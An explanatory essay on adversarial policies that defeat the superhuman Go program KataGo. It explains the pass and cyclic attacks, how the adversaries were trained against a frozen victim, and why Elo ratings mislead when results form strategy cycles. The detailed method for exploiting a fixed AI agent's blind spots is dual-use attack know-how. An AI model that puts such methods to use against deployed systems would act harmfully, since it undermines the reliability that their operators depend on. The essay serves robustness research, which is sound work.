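# Why opponents that defeat superhuman game agents often play badly overall

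## Go, self-play agents and what it means to beat one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. At the settings they used, KataGo plays far better than any human professional. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the new program.

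If playing strength were a single ranking, these results could not all be true, because whoever beats the champion would have to rank above it. Researchers who study such cases call the program under attack, here KataGo, the victim. An adversary is a program trained only to beat one victim, using only legal moves.

### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed. A player may pass instead, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins, after White receives a few points, called komi, to compensate for moving second.

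A stone's liberties are the empty points directly next to it along the lines of the board. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. Because the whole group is captured at once, a single capture can decide a game. A player who loses a group of thirty stones loses thirty points, and the opponent gains roughly thirty.

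A group becomes safe by surrounding empty points, called eyes. If it has only one eye, the opponent can fill every outside liberty and then play into the eye to capture the group. Players call a group with two separate eyes alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. They call a group dead if it cannot make two eyes or escape, even while its stones are still on the board. When two opposing groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, they enter a capturing race, which the side with more liberties usually wins.

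Another rule prevents endless repetition. In a ko, one player captures a single stone and the other could immediately capture back, restoring the earlier position. The ko rule forbids that immediate recapture, and a broader version, superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position. A player who wants to retake a ko must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, so a fight in one corner can depend on stones in the opposite one.

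Human players and computers differ most in how they finish a game. According to course notes from the University of Alberta, people usually stop once they agree which stones are dead, and remove those stones before counting. If they disagree, they play on or call a referee. Programs need a rule that requires no agreement, and most use one that John Tromp and Bill Taylor proposed in 1996. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board, including any that human players would remove as dead, plus one for each empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to that player's stones.

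Suppose White has walled off a corner of forty points with one doomed black stone inside it. Human players would agree to remove the stone and give White the corner. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the corner's empty points connect to both colours and count for neither player, so White must capture the stone before passing. KataGo trains on a slightly more lenient version, which removes enemy stones inside territory that an algorithm can prove would stay safe even if its owner always passed. A large, loosely held corner does not meet that test, and one of the adversaries won by exploiting this.

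### How KataGo works

David Wu, a programmer and Go player, introduced KataGo in 2019. Its design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi without studying human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a neural network combined with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. Its policy head assigns a probability to each possible next move, and its value head estimates the chance that the player to move will win.

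The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At every step it picks the move *c* with the highest value of

*V(c)* + 1.1 × *P(c)* × √*N* / (1 + *N(c)*)

Here *V(c)* is the average evaluation of the positions already examined after move *c*, *P(c)* is the policy head's probability for that move, *N(c)* is the number of earlier passes through it, and *N* is the total number of passes through all the available moves. The left-hand term favours moves that have been evaluated well so far. The other term favours moves that the policy head rates highly, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often. Each pass adds one new position to the tree, and the network's evaluation of that position updates the averages along the path. When the budget runs out, the agent normally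 plays the move with the most passes.

The usual measure of search is visits, the number of positions the agent examines before each move. An agent with one visit plays straight from the policy head without searching. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu compares search to reading, the Go player's word for working out a sequence of moves mentally.

More search visits make the agent stronger in normal games, but the network's outputs determine where those visits go. During development, Wu found that the search could miss a good move by dropping it after a low initial evaluation. In training, KataGo therefore gives some moves a random boost and a minimum number of visits.

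The agent learns through self-play, playing both sides of the board and starting with random moves. The network plays better with search than alone, so the games show what a slightly stronger player would do. Training then pushes the policy head towards the moves the search favoured and the value head towards the actual result of each game. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better games for further training. Wu also trained the network to predict who would own each point at the end and the winning margin. Errors in the ownership predictions show which part of the board the network misjudged, which a win or loss alone does not.

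These additions let KataGo train with much less computation than its predecessors. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips and produced 4.2 million games. It used about 513 V100 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computation on one chip. Volunteers later contributed computing power to a much longer run. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked, the strongest of 2022, took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days to train and was trained on 56.6 million games.

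Both sides in all those games were near-copies of the same player, so situations that KataGo's style rarely produces hardly appear in them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that an opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. The full version of their paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), describes a small, well-understood example. Early versions of KataGo misplayed a notoriously difficult corner opening called the Flying Dagger, and this was fixed by adding positions from that opening to the training run by hand. When Tseng and colleagues trained a Go agent without those positions, it showed a similar weakness and lost a game to a professional who played the opening.

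### Best responses, equilibrium and ratings

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. A strategy specifies a move, or a probability for each move, in every position that could arise. A KataGo network with frozen weights and a set number of visits is a strategy, though one far too large to write out.

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to show the remaining ideas. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The best response to an opponent is the strategy that scores highest against that opponent. Against a player who always chooses rock, the best response is to always play paper, which earns +1 every time. Against a player who chooses each option with probability one third, every strategy averages 0.

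That even mixture is the equilibrium strategy. Two strategies are in equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees an average score no lower than the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0. However, the even mixture averages 0 even against someone who always plays rock, whereas paper would win every round.

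Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. It is the score a best response achieves against the strategy, minus the value of the game. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

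The same definition applies to Go. A komi such as 6.5 rules out draws, so one colour always wins with perfect play. Two perfect players who alternate colours therefore each win half their games. If an opponent alternates colours and wins 90 per cent of its games against an agent, the agent's exploitability is at least 40 percentage points. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound, because a better response may exist, and Go has too many possible states (about 10<sup>172</sup>) for anyone to compute the best one.

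A beats B if A wins more than half of their games. This relation is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In rock-paper-scissors it is not transitive, because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper. Three strategies related this way form a strategy cycle. The novice, the adversary and KataGo also form a cycle, because the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice.

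Elo ratings, which Go and chess players use to rank themselves, cannot represent a cycle in which each player beats the next. Each player has one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. A player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) of their games, so equal ratings mean 50 per cent and a lead of 400 points means about 91 per cent. In a round robin of always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors, each entrant wins once and loses once, so all three end up with the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest for every pairing, although the winner of each is certain.

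### How strong KataGo is

The claim that KataGo is superhuman rests on Elo ratings. KataGo has played no long formal match against the world's best professionals, so Wang and colleagues estimated its rating indirectly. They started from ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. They assumed that it would beat the strongest living player at least nine times in ten, which put it 400 points above that player's rating of 3845. They then used games between programs to compare ELF OpenGo with an early KataGo network, and that network with the 2022 one, extrapolating to account for differences in the amount of search. This gave the 2022 network a rating of 2738 with no search, the level of a weak professional. The rating rises quickly with search and passes the best human's beyond about 128 visits.

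Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for a newer network at about 64 visits. Their estimate starts from the 2738 figure, so it does not independently check the earlier estimate. The threshold is lower because KataGo's networks had improved in the meantime.

| Player | Visits per move | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network | 1 (no search) | 2738 |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 8 | 3063 |
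| Strongest human, 2022 | | 3845 |
| Highest human rating on record, May 2024 | | 3877 |
| KataGo, December 2023 network | 64 | 3951 |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 512 | 4500 |

The rating estimate is uncertain for several reasons. Wang and colleagues point out that twenty straight wins are statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83 per cent, and that the calculation assumes ratings are transitive at high levels of play. The extrapolation from 1,600 visits to 80,000 also contributes more than 800 rating points. An independent check comes from the online server KGS, where people play bots directly. A slightly older KataGo network with no search ranked there at about the level of a top-100 European player.

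Most of the relevant experiments gave KataGo 4,096 visits or more. The ratings in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* imply a strength of about 5,120 points for the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. At that strength, the best human would win roughly one game in 1,300. Even if the estimate is several hundred points too high, KataGo would still be far ahead of every professional, provided the professional plays ordinary Go and doesn't target a particular weakness in KataGo.

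## Why beating one fixed opponent does not require playing well

An adversary can regularly beat a superhuman Go program without being extraordinarily good at Go, because its training rewards only wins against that program. Rating systems then hide the adversary's lack of general skill.

### Training against a single frozen opponent

In an ordinary two-player game, the value of a move depends on how the opponent chooses to answer it. Freezing the victim removes that choice and turns the game into a single-player problem, as *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed for games between simulated robots. The adversary moves, the victim's network replies, and the adversary faces a new position. The adversary can learn to predict and use these replies, just as it could with gravity in a physics simulation. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues,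 2020) used the same reduction to search for best responses with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward.

Go has no dice or hidden cards, so the adversary's expected score against its victim is a sum over every possible complete game *z*:

score = Σ *p(z)* × *v(z)* × *u(z)*

Here *u(z)* is 1 if the adversary wins game *z* and 0 if it loses. *v(z)* is the product of the probabilities that the victim gives to each of its own moves in that game, and *p(z)* is the same product for the adversary's moves. Training changes *p* to raise the total, while *v* stays fixed.

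The formula includes no other opponent, so an adversary that loses every game to beginners scores the same as one that beats professionals if both do equally well against the victim.

The factor *v(z)* also makes most possible Go games irrelevant to the adversary's score. If the victim would never play a certain move, *v(z)* is zero for every game that contains it, so the score is the same whether the adversary would answer with the best move on the board or fill in its own eyes. Many strategies therefore tie as best responses. They agree in the positions that the victim reaches but can differ everywhere else, and training gives no reason to prefer a sensible one. When a human plays a move that KataGo would not have played, the adversary's network still outputs a reply, but it was never trained to make that reply a good one.

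Suppose, as an extreme case, that a victim always gives the same reply to the same sequence of moves, and that White has beaten it once. White can then win every game against this victim by repeating the moves from that game, so a list of those moves is a best response. The list fails as soon as another opponent replies differently. KataGo's search involves some randomness, so an adversary has to handle a family of similar games, but that family is still a tiny part of Go.

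In self-play, the opponent changes along with the learner. If an agent develops a bad habit that its copies can exploit, it starts losing, and training corrects the habit. A frozen victim can exploit only the mistakes it could already exploit when it was frozen.

Wang and colleagues found that this skill can be narrow when they tested an adversary against two versions of KataGo. The adversary trained first against an older, weaker network and then against progressively newer ones. By the end it won nearly every game against the newest network playing without search, but its win rate against the older one had fallen to about 22 per cent. In a separate comparison, an adversary trained against the older network did better against it than against the newer one.

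Poker researchers had documented the same brittleness years earlier. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling built approximate best responses to seven programs that played a two-player form of Texas Hold'em. They typically recorded five million hands of a program's play, counted how often it folded, called or raised in each type of situation, and calculated the strategy that would win most against those frequencies.

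Each best response beat the program it targeted. Each then played the other six programs and CFR5, whose strategy was close to equilibrium. The best responses lost 42 of these 49 pairings, and all seven exceptions came from the responses to three closely related programs.

One of the targets, A60, was a very bad player. The best response to A60 won 2.17 small bets per hand from it, almost three times what a player loses by folding every hand. CFR5 also beat A60, but the six best responses to other targets lost to it.

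### What a single rating leaves out

A three-player example shows what happens when someone tries to rank players from such results. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. An even contest has log-odds of 0, a 97 per cent win rate has 3.48 and a 99 per cent win rate has 4.60. The loser's log-odds are the negative of the winner's.

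On this scale, the Elo prediction for a game is the difference between the two players' ratings, and one unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points. Suppose the adversary beats KataGo by *a*, KataGo beats a human novice by *b*, and the novice beats the adversary by *c*.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, obtain ratings from such a table by averaging. Each player's rating is its mean log-odds against everyone in the pool, counting 0 against itself:

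- adversary: (*a* − *c*)/3
- KataGo: (*b* − *a*)/3
- human: (*c* − *b*)/3

These ratings predict that the adversary beats KataGo by (*a* − *c*)/3 − (*b* − *a*)/3, which is (2*a* − *b* − *c*)/3. The true figure is *a*, so the prediction falls short by (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3, as do the predictions for the other two pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues call this shortfall the cyclic component and the rating differences the transitive component.

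Suppose *a* corresponds to a 97 per cent win rate for the adversary against KataGo, and *b* and *c* correspond to 99 per cent win rates for KataGo against a novice and for the novice against the adversary. The 99 per cent figures are illustrative, and KataGo's true win rate against a novice is surely higher. The ratings are then −0.37 for the adversary, +0.37 for KataGo and 0 for the novice, or about −65, +65 and 0 on the Elo scale.

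| Pairing | True log-odds | Rating difference | Cyclic part | True win rate | Win rate the ratings predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary against KataGo | 3.48 | −0.75 | 4.22 | 97% | 32% |
| KataGo against human | 4.60 | 0.37 | 4.22 | 99% | 59% |
| Human against adversary | 4.60 | 0.37 | 4.22 | 99% | 59% |

The player who usually loses the first pairing has the higher rating, and the ratings predict close contests in the other two, although all three results are nearly certain. Rating software usually fits win rates instead of averaging log-odds, but with equal numbers of games in each pairing, it would place all three players within about ten Elo points of one another and so wrongly predict close contests in every pairing.

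No choice of ratings would fix this. The adversary's rating minus KataGo's, plus KataGo's minus the human's, plus the human's minus the adversary's, is always zero. The true log-odds for the same three pairings, in the same order, add up to *a* + *b* + *c*, which here is 12.67. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can reproduce a table of results exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero in this way for every set of three players.

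*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) states that, in general, any such table splits in exactly one way into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Three players have three pairings, which take three numbers to describe. Ratings account for two of these numbers, and the cyclic part supplies the third. A hundred players have 4,950 pairings, and ratings can account for only 99 of the numbers needed to describe them.

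Balduzzi and colleagues recover some of the missing information by giving each player two extra numbers, used as coordinates on a plane. In the three-player example, the adversary, KataGo and the human would be equally spaced around a circle. The prediction for each pairing is the rating difference plus a bonus for the player who comes just before the other, going round the circle in a fixed direction. With a suitable radius, the bonus equals the cyclic part.

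They tested this on published results for eight Go programs: seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, and an older program called Zen. The results contained a strategy cycle. A version of AlphaGo with a value network won 70 per cent of its games against a version with a policy network, the policy-network version won all its games against Zen, and Zen won 60 per cent of its games against the value-network version. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings, while predictions that included the two extra numbers gave the right favourite in all three.

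A game can have a cyclic part without containing a strategy cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60 per cent of the time. The order of the players is clear. But ratings that fit the first two results would predict that A beats C 69 per cent of the time, so a small cyclic part remains. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are typically like this, with a consistent order but margins that do not add up. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives rare examples of fully transitive games for which a related decomposition yields only cyclic components.

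### How a win over KataGo inflates a rating

Elo is even more misleading when the only evidence about a player is its record against one opponent. The strongest adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points. KataGo's estimated rating at that setting is about 5,120, so the adversary's would be about 5,740. The best human on record could expect to beat a player with that rating roughly once in 45,000 games, but the adversary loses to novices.

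Tony Wang, who co-led the work with Adam Gleave, made a similar calculation in an online discussion. The same adversary won 3.5 per cent of its games against ELF OpenGo, which it had never trained against. A player who won 3.5 per cent of games against the top-ranked human, whose rating was then 3828, would be rated about 3245 and rank in the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so by this logic the adversary should play at least as well as a leading professional, but it had lost to Wang, who described himself as a weak amateur.

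The size of the error depends on who else is in the rating pool. If the pool contains the adversary, the human and ten copies of KataGo, averaging log-odds as before puts the adversary about 420 points above KataGo and more than 1,000 points above the human, even though the human beats the adversary 99 times in 100. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that adding copies of an agent that a player beats will inflate that player's rating.

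Elo is still popular, partly because it needs few games and does not require every player to have played every other. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) lists game-playing agents and the Chatbot Arena ranking of language models among Elo's uses. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo is good at deciding which of two players is better when data are sparse, but that it can rank a whole field in the wrong order even when the true relations between players are transitive.

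### Why the winners that researchers find tend to be weak

The main reason a training run finds a weak winner before a strong one is probably that general strength takes much more compute. To win 97.3 per cent of games through general strength, an opponent would need to be about 620 points stronger than KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated that the larger networks that followed the one they attacked might be up to 150 points stronger, enough to win about 70 per cent of games. Even that improvement came from continuing a training run that had already used more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days.

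An opponent trained only to beat KataGo just has to find a mistake that KataGo makes and learn to provoke it. Such mistakes must exist, since no agent can play a game as large as Go perfectly. Finding them may still take a lot of computation, because self-play tends to remove the obvious ones. Training the two main adversaries against KataGo took about 0.13 per cent and 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo itself.

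Timbers and colleagues suggest using the amount of training needed to find a winning strategy against a program as a measure of its strength. A chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play is much better than one that always resigns. Exploitability does not distinguish them, because both lose every game to a best response, but finding the winning strategy takes more training against the first program.

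Wang and colleagues started their adversaries from random weights, partly because their rules did not allow the attacker to copy KataGo's weights. They also expected a random start to encourage the search for weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might have become only a slightly better Go player. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40 and needs about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position. KataGo used networks of that size only early in its own training, so the adversary probably lacks the capacity to match KataGo's general skill.

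Finally, the definition of an attack favours weak winners. Wang and colleagues judged their adversaries by win rate and by the computation they used, which rules out training KataGo for longer or letting it search more deeply. A more efficient training method might produce a stronger player than KataGo with a fraction of the computation, but they would have hesitated to call that an attack. They wanted a non-transitive result, in which the adversary beats the victim but loses to some opponent whom the victim beats.

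An opponent that beat KataGo by playing better Go would be published as a new Go program, not as an attack. The published attacks are therefore a selected sample, and their adversaries' bad play is little evidence of how often an opponent capable of beating KataGo would be weak. But this selection does not explain the central finding, that a novice-level program wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo.

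### Strong players can exploit too

The rules of Go don't require an exploiter to be weak. With a komi that rules out draws, one side can force a win from any position. A player could always make a winning move when one exists and, in a lost position, make whichever move is most likely to draw a mistake from KataGo. These moves wouldn't worsen the player's result against a perfect opponent, who would win from there anyway. This player would be a best response to KataGo and would also have an exploitability of zero.

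In rock-paper-scissors, no strategy can both do as well as possible against always-rock and play well against everyone else, because the best response to always-rock is always-paper, which loses every round to scissors. An ideal Go player that does both exists in principle, although nobody can compute it, so the weakness of Go adversaries comes from how researchers find them and how much computation the search takes.

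In poker, exploiting one habit usually means taking risks against others, but Johanson and colleagues found that this trade-off can be surprisingly mild. They calculated each counter-strategy for a modified game in which the opponent must follow the recorded habits with probability *p* and may otherwise play as it likes. Setting *p* to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response. In between, the counter-strategy exploits the habits while guarding against an opponent who abandons them. They called the result a restricted Nash response, and for each target they chose *p* so that the response's exploitability stayed near 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand.

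The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The averages cover all eight opponents, including the target.

| Target program | Best response against its target | Best response, average | Restricted response against its target | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
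| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

The restricted responses gave up nearly three-quarters of the winnings against the two weakest programs, A60 and A80, but almost none against the three S programs. They won 36 of the 49 pairings with opponents they had not targeted, compared with seven for the best responses. CFR5, which was not designed to exploit any opponent, averaged 56, and several restricted responses matched or beat that average. All seven restricted responses still lost to CFR5 head to head, by small margins.

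More recent work confirms the pattern in smaller games, where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. Li and Huang (2026) studied Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*. Against one opponent that strayed slightly from equilibrium in many situations, a restricted response with *p* at 0.5 won 46 per cent as much as a full best response but was only 6 per cent as exploitable.

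Li and Huang's own method builds a counter-strategy from the hands it has seen. It computes the worst loss that any opponent could inflict on that strategy, and plays the strategy only if the loss stays within a set limit. The strategies it played had an exploitability of 0.15 chips per hand. Li and Huang also tried mixing a full best response with equilibrium play, using the same information about the opponent. The mixture had an exploitability of 2.04 because it kept the best response's weaknesses.

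The clearest example of a strong exploiter in Go is Kellin Pelrine, an expert player and a co-author of the attack on KataGo. Pelrine learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and then, playing without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against one of the top-ranked KataGo bots on the KGS server. Pelrine remained just as good at ordinary Go. A professional would presumably still beat Pelrine in a normal game, and KataGo beats professionals who do not know the trick, so the three also form a strategy cycle, even though none of them is a weak player.

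## The Go adversaries: how they were trained, how they win and how weakly they play

Wang and colleagues trained two main adversaries with one method, adapted from KataGo's own. The pass adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass too early, which many Go players refused to count as a defeat. The researchers then blocked early passes and trained again. The resulting cyclic adversary, which has the 97 per cent win rate, wins by capturing a cyclic group, a large group of stones that loops round and joins itself.

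### Training against KataGo

The method assumes that the attacker can feed any position to a copy of KataGo's network and read the output, but cannot see the weights.

Wang and colleagues use the term "victim-play" for training an adversary against a frozen victim. The adversary's network learns only from positions where it was the adversary's turn. If it learned from both sides of each game, as in self-play, it would partly learn to imitate KataGo, but the aim is to exploit KataGo's mistakes.

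The adversary's search also differs from that of an ordinary Go program, which uses its own network to choose moves for both players when it looks ahead. The adversary uses its own network only for its own simulated turns, where it picks moves by much the same formula as KataGo. On the opponent's simulated turns, it runs the position through the victim's network and samples a move from the probabilities that the policy head assigns.

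Suppose, for example, that the adversary can set a trap that wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo answers it, and that KataGo's policy head gives ignoring it a probability of 90 per cent. An ordinary search would soon concentrate its visits on KataGo's correct answer and rate the trap as hopeless. The adversary's search has KataGo ignore the trap in nine passes out of ten, so the trap's average value is near 0.9 and the adversary sets it, though a sound Go player would not.

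This version of the search takes little compute, but it treats the victim as if it never searched. Wang and colleagues also wrote a version that runs the victim's whole search at every simulated reply. That multiplies the compute by the victim's number of visits, which is impractical when the victim uses thousands of visits, so they trained with the first version.

A network with random weights loses almost every game against a strong opponent, which makes it hard to learn anything. Like KataGo, the adversary's network predicts which player will own each point on the board, and it can learn from these predictions even when it loses. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents. KataGo's developers publish the networks from every stage of its training, called checkpoints, and the adversary moved on to a later checkpoint whenever it won more than half its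 games against the current one.

The pass adversary's curriculum had six KataGo checkpoints, starting about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, all playing without search. The cyclic adversary's curriculum had 28 stages. It began with a very early checkpoint, whose network was no bigger than the adversary's own, and reached the 2022 network at stage 11. From then on the network stayed the same while its search increased from 2 visits to 131,072, and the win rate needed to advance was raised to 75 per cent.

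| | Pass adversary | Cyclic adversary | KataGo, 2022 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 91,800 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| V100 GPU-days | 20.4 | 2,223 | at least 15,881 |
| Share of KataGo's computation | 0.13% | 14% | |
| V100 time per game | 19 seconds | 190 seconds | 24 seconds |

The cyclic adversary's training games took so much computation on average because the late ones were against a victim that searched heavily. Much of that computation added little, since a version trained with only 7.6 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo already won 94 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. These percentages understate the computation the attack needs, because they leave out the training of the network that the adversary consults for every one of its opponent's replies.

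### The pass attack

The pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It walls off one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones if play continued, but it passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary wins because, under Tromp-Taylor rules, its corner counts in full and the empty points around its scattered stones do not count for KataGo.

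Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and kept playing and won the other three. After its last move, its value head always gave it a better than 99.5 per cent chance of winning. On average its network predicted a win by about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6 per cent of the time, close to the actual 98.8 per cent. A neural network can therefore judge these positions correctly if it has trained on them.

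Earlier KataGo networks made this mistake even against untrained opponents. The first checkpoint in the pass adversary's curriculum, playing without search, lost every game to a script that placed stones at random and passed when passing would win. The 2022 network was more robust. The best simple script against it, which played random moves around the edge of the board, won 45 per cent of its games as White, mostly because of komi.

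KataGo can defeat the pass attack with a small amount of search. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent, though a version that simulated KataGo's search exactly won 88 per cent. At 16 visits that version won only 8 per cent, and from 32 visits the attack failed altogether.

### The dispute over the rules

The pass attack became public in November 2022, and many Go players were unimpressed. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), one wrote that the adversary was "just winning on some technicality". Others noted that their server removes dead stones before counting, so KataGo would have won there. The project's own website, under *Pass attack*, also describes KataGo's prediction of victory as "in a way" right.

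In an online discussion of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one critic argued that the researchers had made KataGo play under rules it had not trained with. Tony Wang replied that the rules were the same and called the result "a genuine exploit of the KataGo policy network".

Wang was right on that point. KataGo's training rules remove dead stones only from provably safe territory. KataGo's territory in the published games was not provably safe, so KataGo would have lost them under every area-scoring rule set it has ever supported. The critic looked up the definition and withdrew the claim. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass more readily against people. Wu told them that this rule set made up a few per cent of KataGo's training games, or 10 to 20 per cent counting variants that differ only in ko and self-capture rules.

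Another participant accepted all of this but saw no fault worth fixing, because the policy head's job is to suggest moves to the search, and a small amount of search shows that a pass would lose. They added that training the network on such odd positions might use up capacity it needs for real games, or make it tiresome for human opponents who want to stop once the result is clear.

That objection is harder to answer. People seldom run KataGo with fewer than 32 visits, and the abstract that forum members quoted in November 2022 had reported a stronger result, over 80 per cent wins at 64 visits. That result did not hold when Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests with settings closer to match play. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) respond in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that KataGo has no built-in idea of how people play Go, so its safety under human rules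 is "largely a lucky coincidence". That may be true, but the pass attack alone would be weak evidence of a flaw in KataGo's ordinary play.

Wang and colleagues responded by changing KataGo's code so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own provably safe territory. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits each. The pass adversary lost every game against the patched program.

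The patch created a new weakness. Sometimes whichever player moves first in part of the board will lose stones there, a standoff called seki, and the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo had to play and lose its stones. In a side experiment, an adversary that started from an early KataGo checkpoint learned to win this way, but it lost to the unpatched program. The researchers therefore tested the cyclic adversary against both versions. It did slightly better against the unpatched one, so its wins do not depend on the patch.

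### One cyclic attack, move by move

*Game analysis*, on the project's website, shows a typical game with commentary by Kellin Pelrine. The patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, and a version of the cyclic adversary from late in its training plays White with 600.

White's opening is poor. By move 9 KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90 per cent, and a strong human playing Black would also be well ahead. At move 20, in one quarter of the board, White starts building a small group that any competent player would call dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges, which leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helps White later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it ignores White's moves there.

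From move 74, White uses the supposedly dead stones as the core of an encirclement. KataGo's stones already form a loop around them, and over more than 100 moves White builds a second ring around that loop.

Later in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a forum member worked out from the published games why this is dangerous. White's stones fill the space inside the loop where KataGo's group would normally have its eyes. They look dead, but KataGo cannot capture them immediately, and White can meanwhile fill the loop's liberties from outside. This creates a capturing race, but KataGo does not play as if it were in one.

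Until White's move 189, KataGo could still have saved the loop and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for a few months might have found a saving move. After move 189, the game ran for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning can swing sharply near the end of a game. In a second game, at 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91 per cent at move 248, less than 1 per cent at move 250 and more than 99 per cent at move 254. It collapsed and recovered once more before the adversary captured the group at move 273.

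### How often the cyclic attack works

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and all four results are for the unpatched 2022 network. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere between about 58 and 84 per cent. KataGo also had to run its ten-million-visit search on 1,024 parallel threads, which makes it somewhat weaker than the same search on a single thread would be. More search clearly helps KataGo, but it isn't a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

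KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary then stopped working, but retrained adversaries still beat the December 2023 network, as *Positional adversarial training* reports.

The website's *Cyclic attack* lists ten games the adversary played against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it has almost nothing left if the trap fails.

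Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In four, the adversary could have captured the looped group immediately, or on its next turn with correct play, but it made another move and let KataGo escape. In the other six, KataGo broke through the ring or connected the loop to another group. Those moves were also natural ways to finish a won game, so KataGo may have made them without detecting the danger.

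A lead on the board gives KataGo little protection. Pelrine beat the KataGo bot on KGS even after letting it place nine extra stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. A forum member then used the same trick to beat a KataGo bot that searched only about 50 positions per move. They played under Japanese rules, which have players remove dead stones before counting, so the earlier complaint about scoring did not apply. Another member had killed a large KataGo group but still lost because they neglected the rest of the board. One poster, who had thought the criticism of the pass attack was mostly deserved, called the new version "a redemption story".

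### How the trap developed during training

Wang and colleagues sampled games at regular points in the adversary's training, and an expert on the team looked for patterns. Early on, before it adopted the loop strategy, the adversary beat the weakest KataGo checkpoint by captures that followed no plan a human could describe. KataGo's early networks miscounted liberties in many kinds of position.

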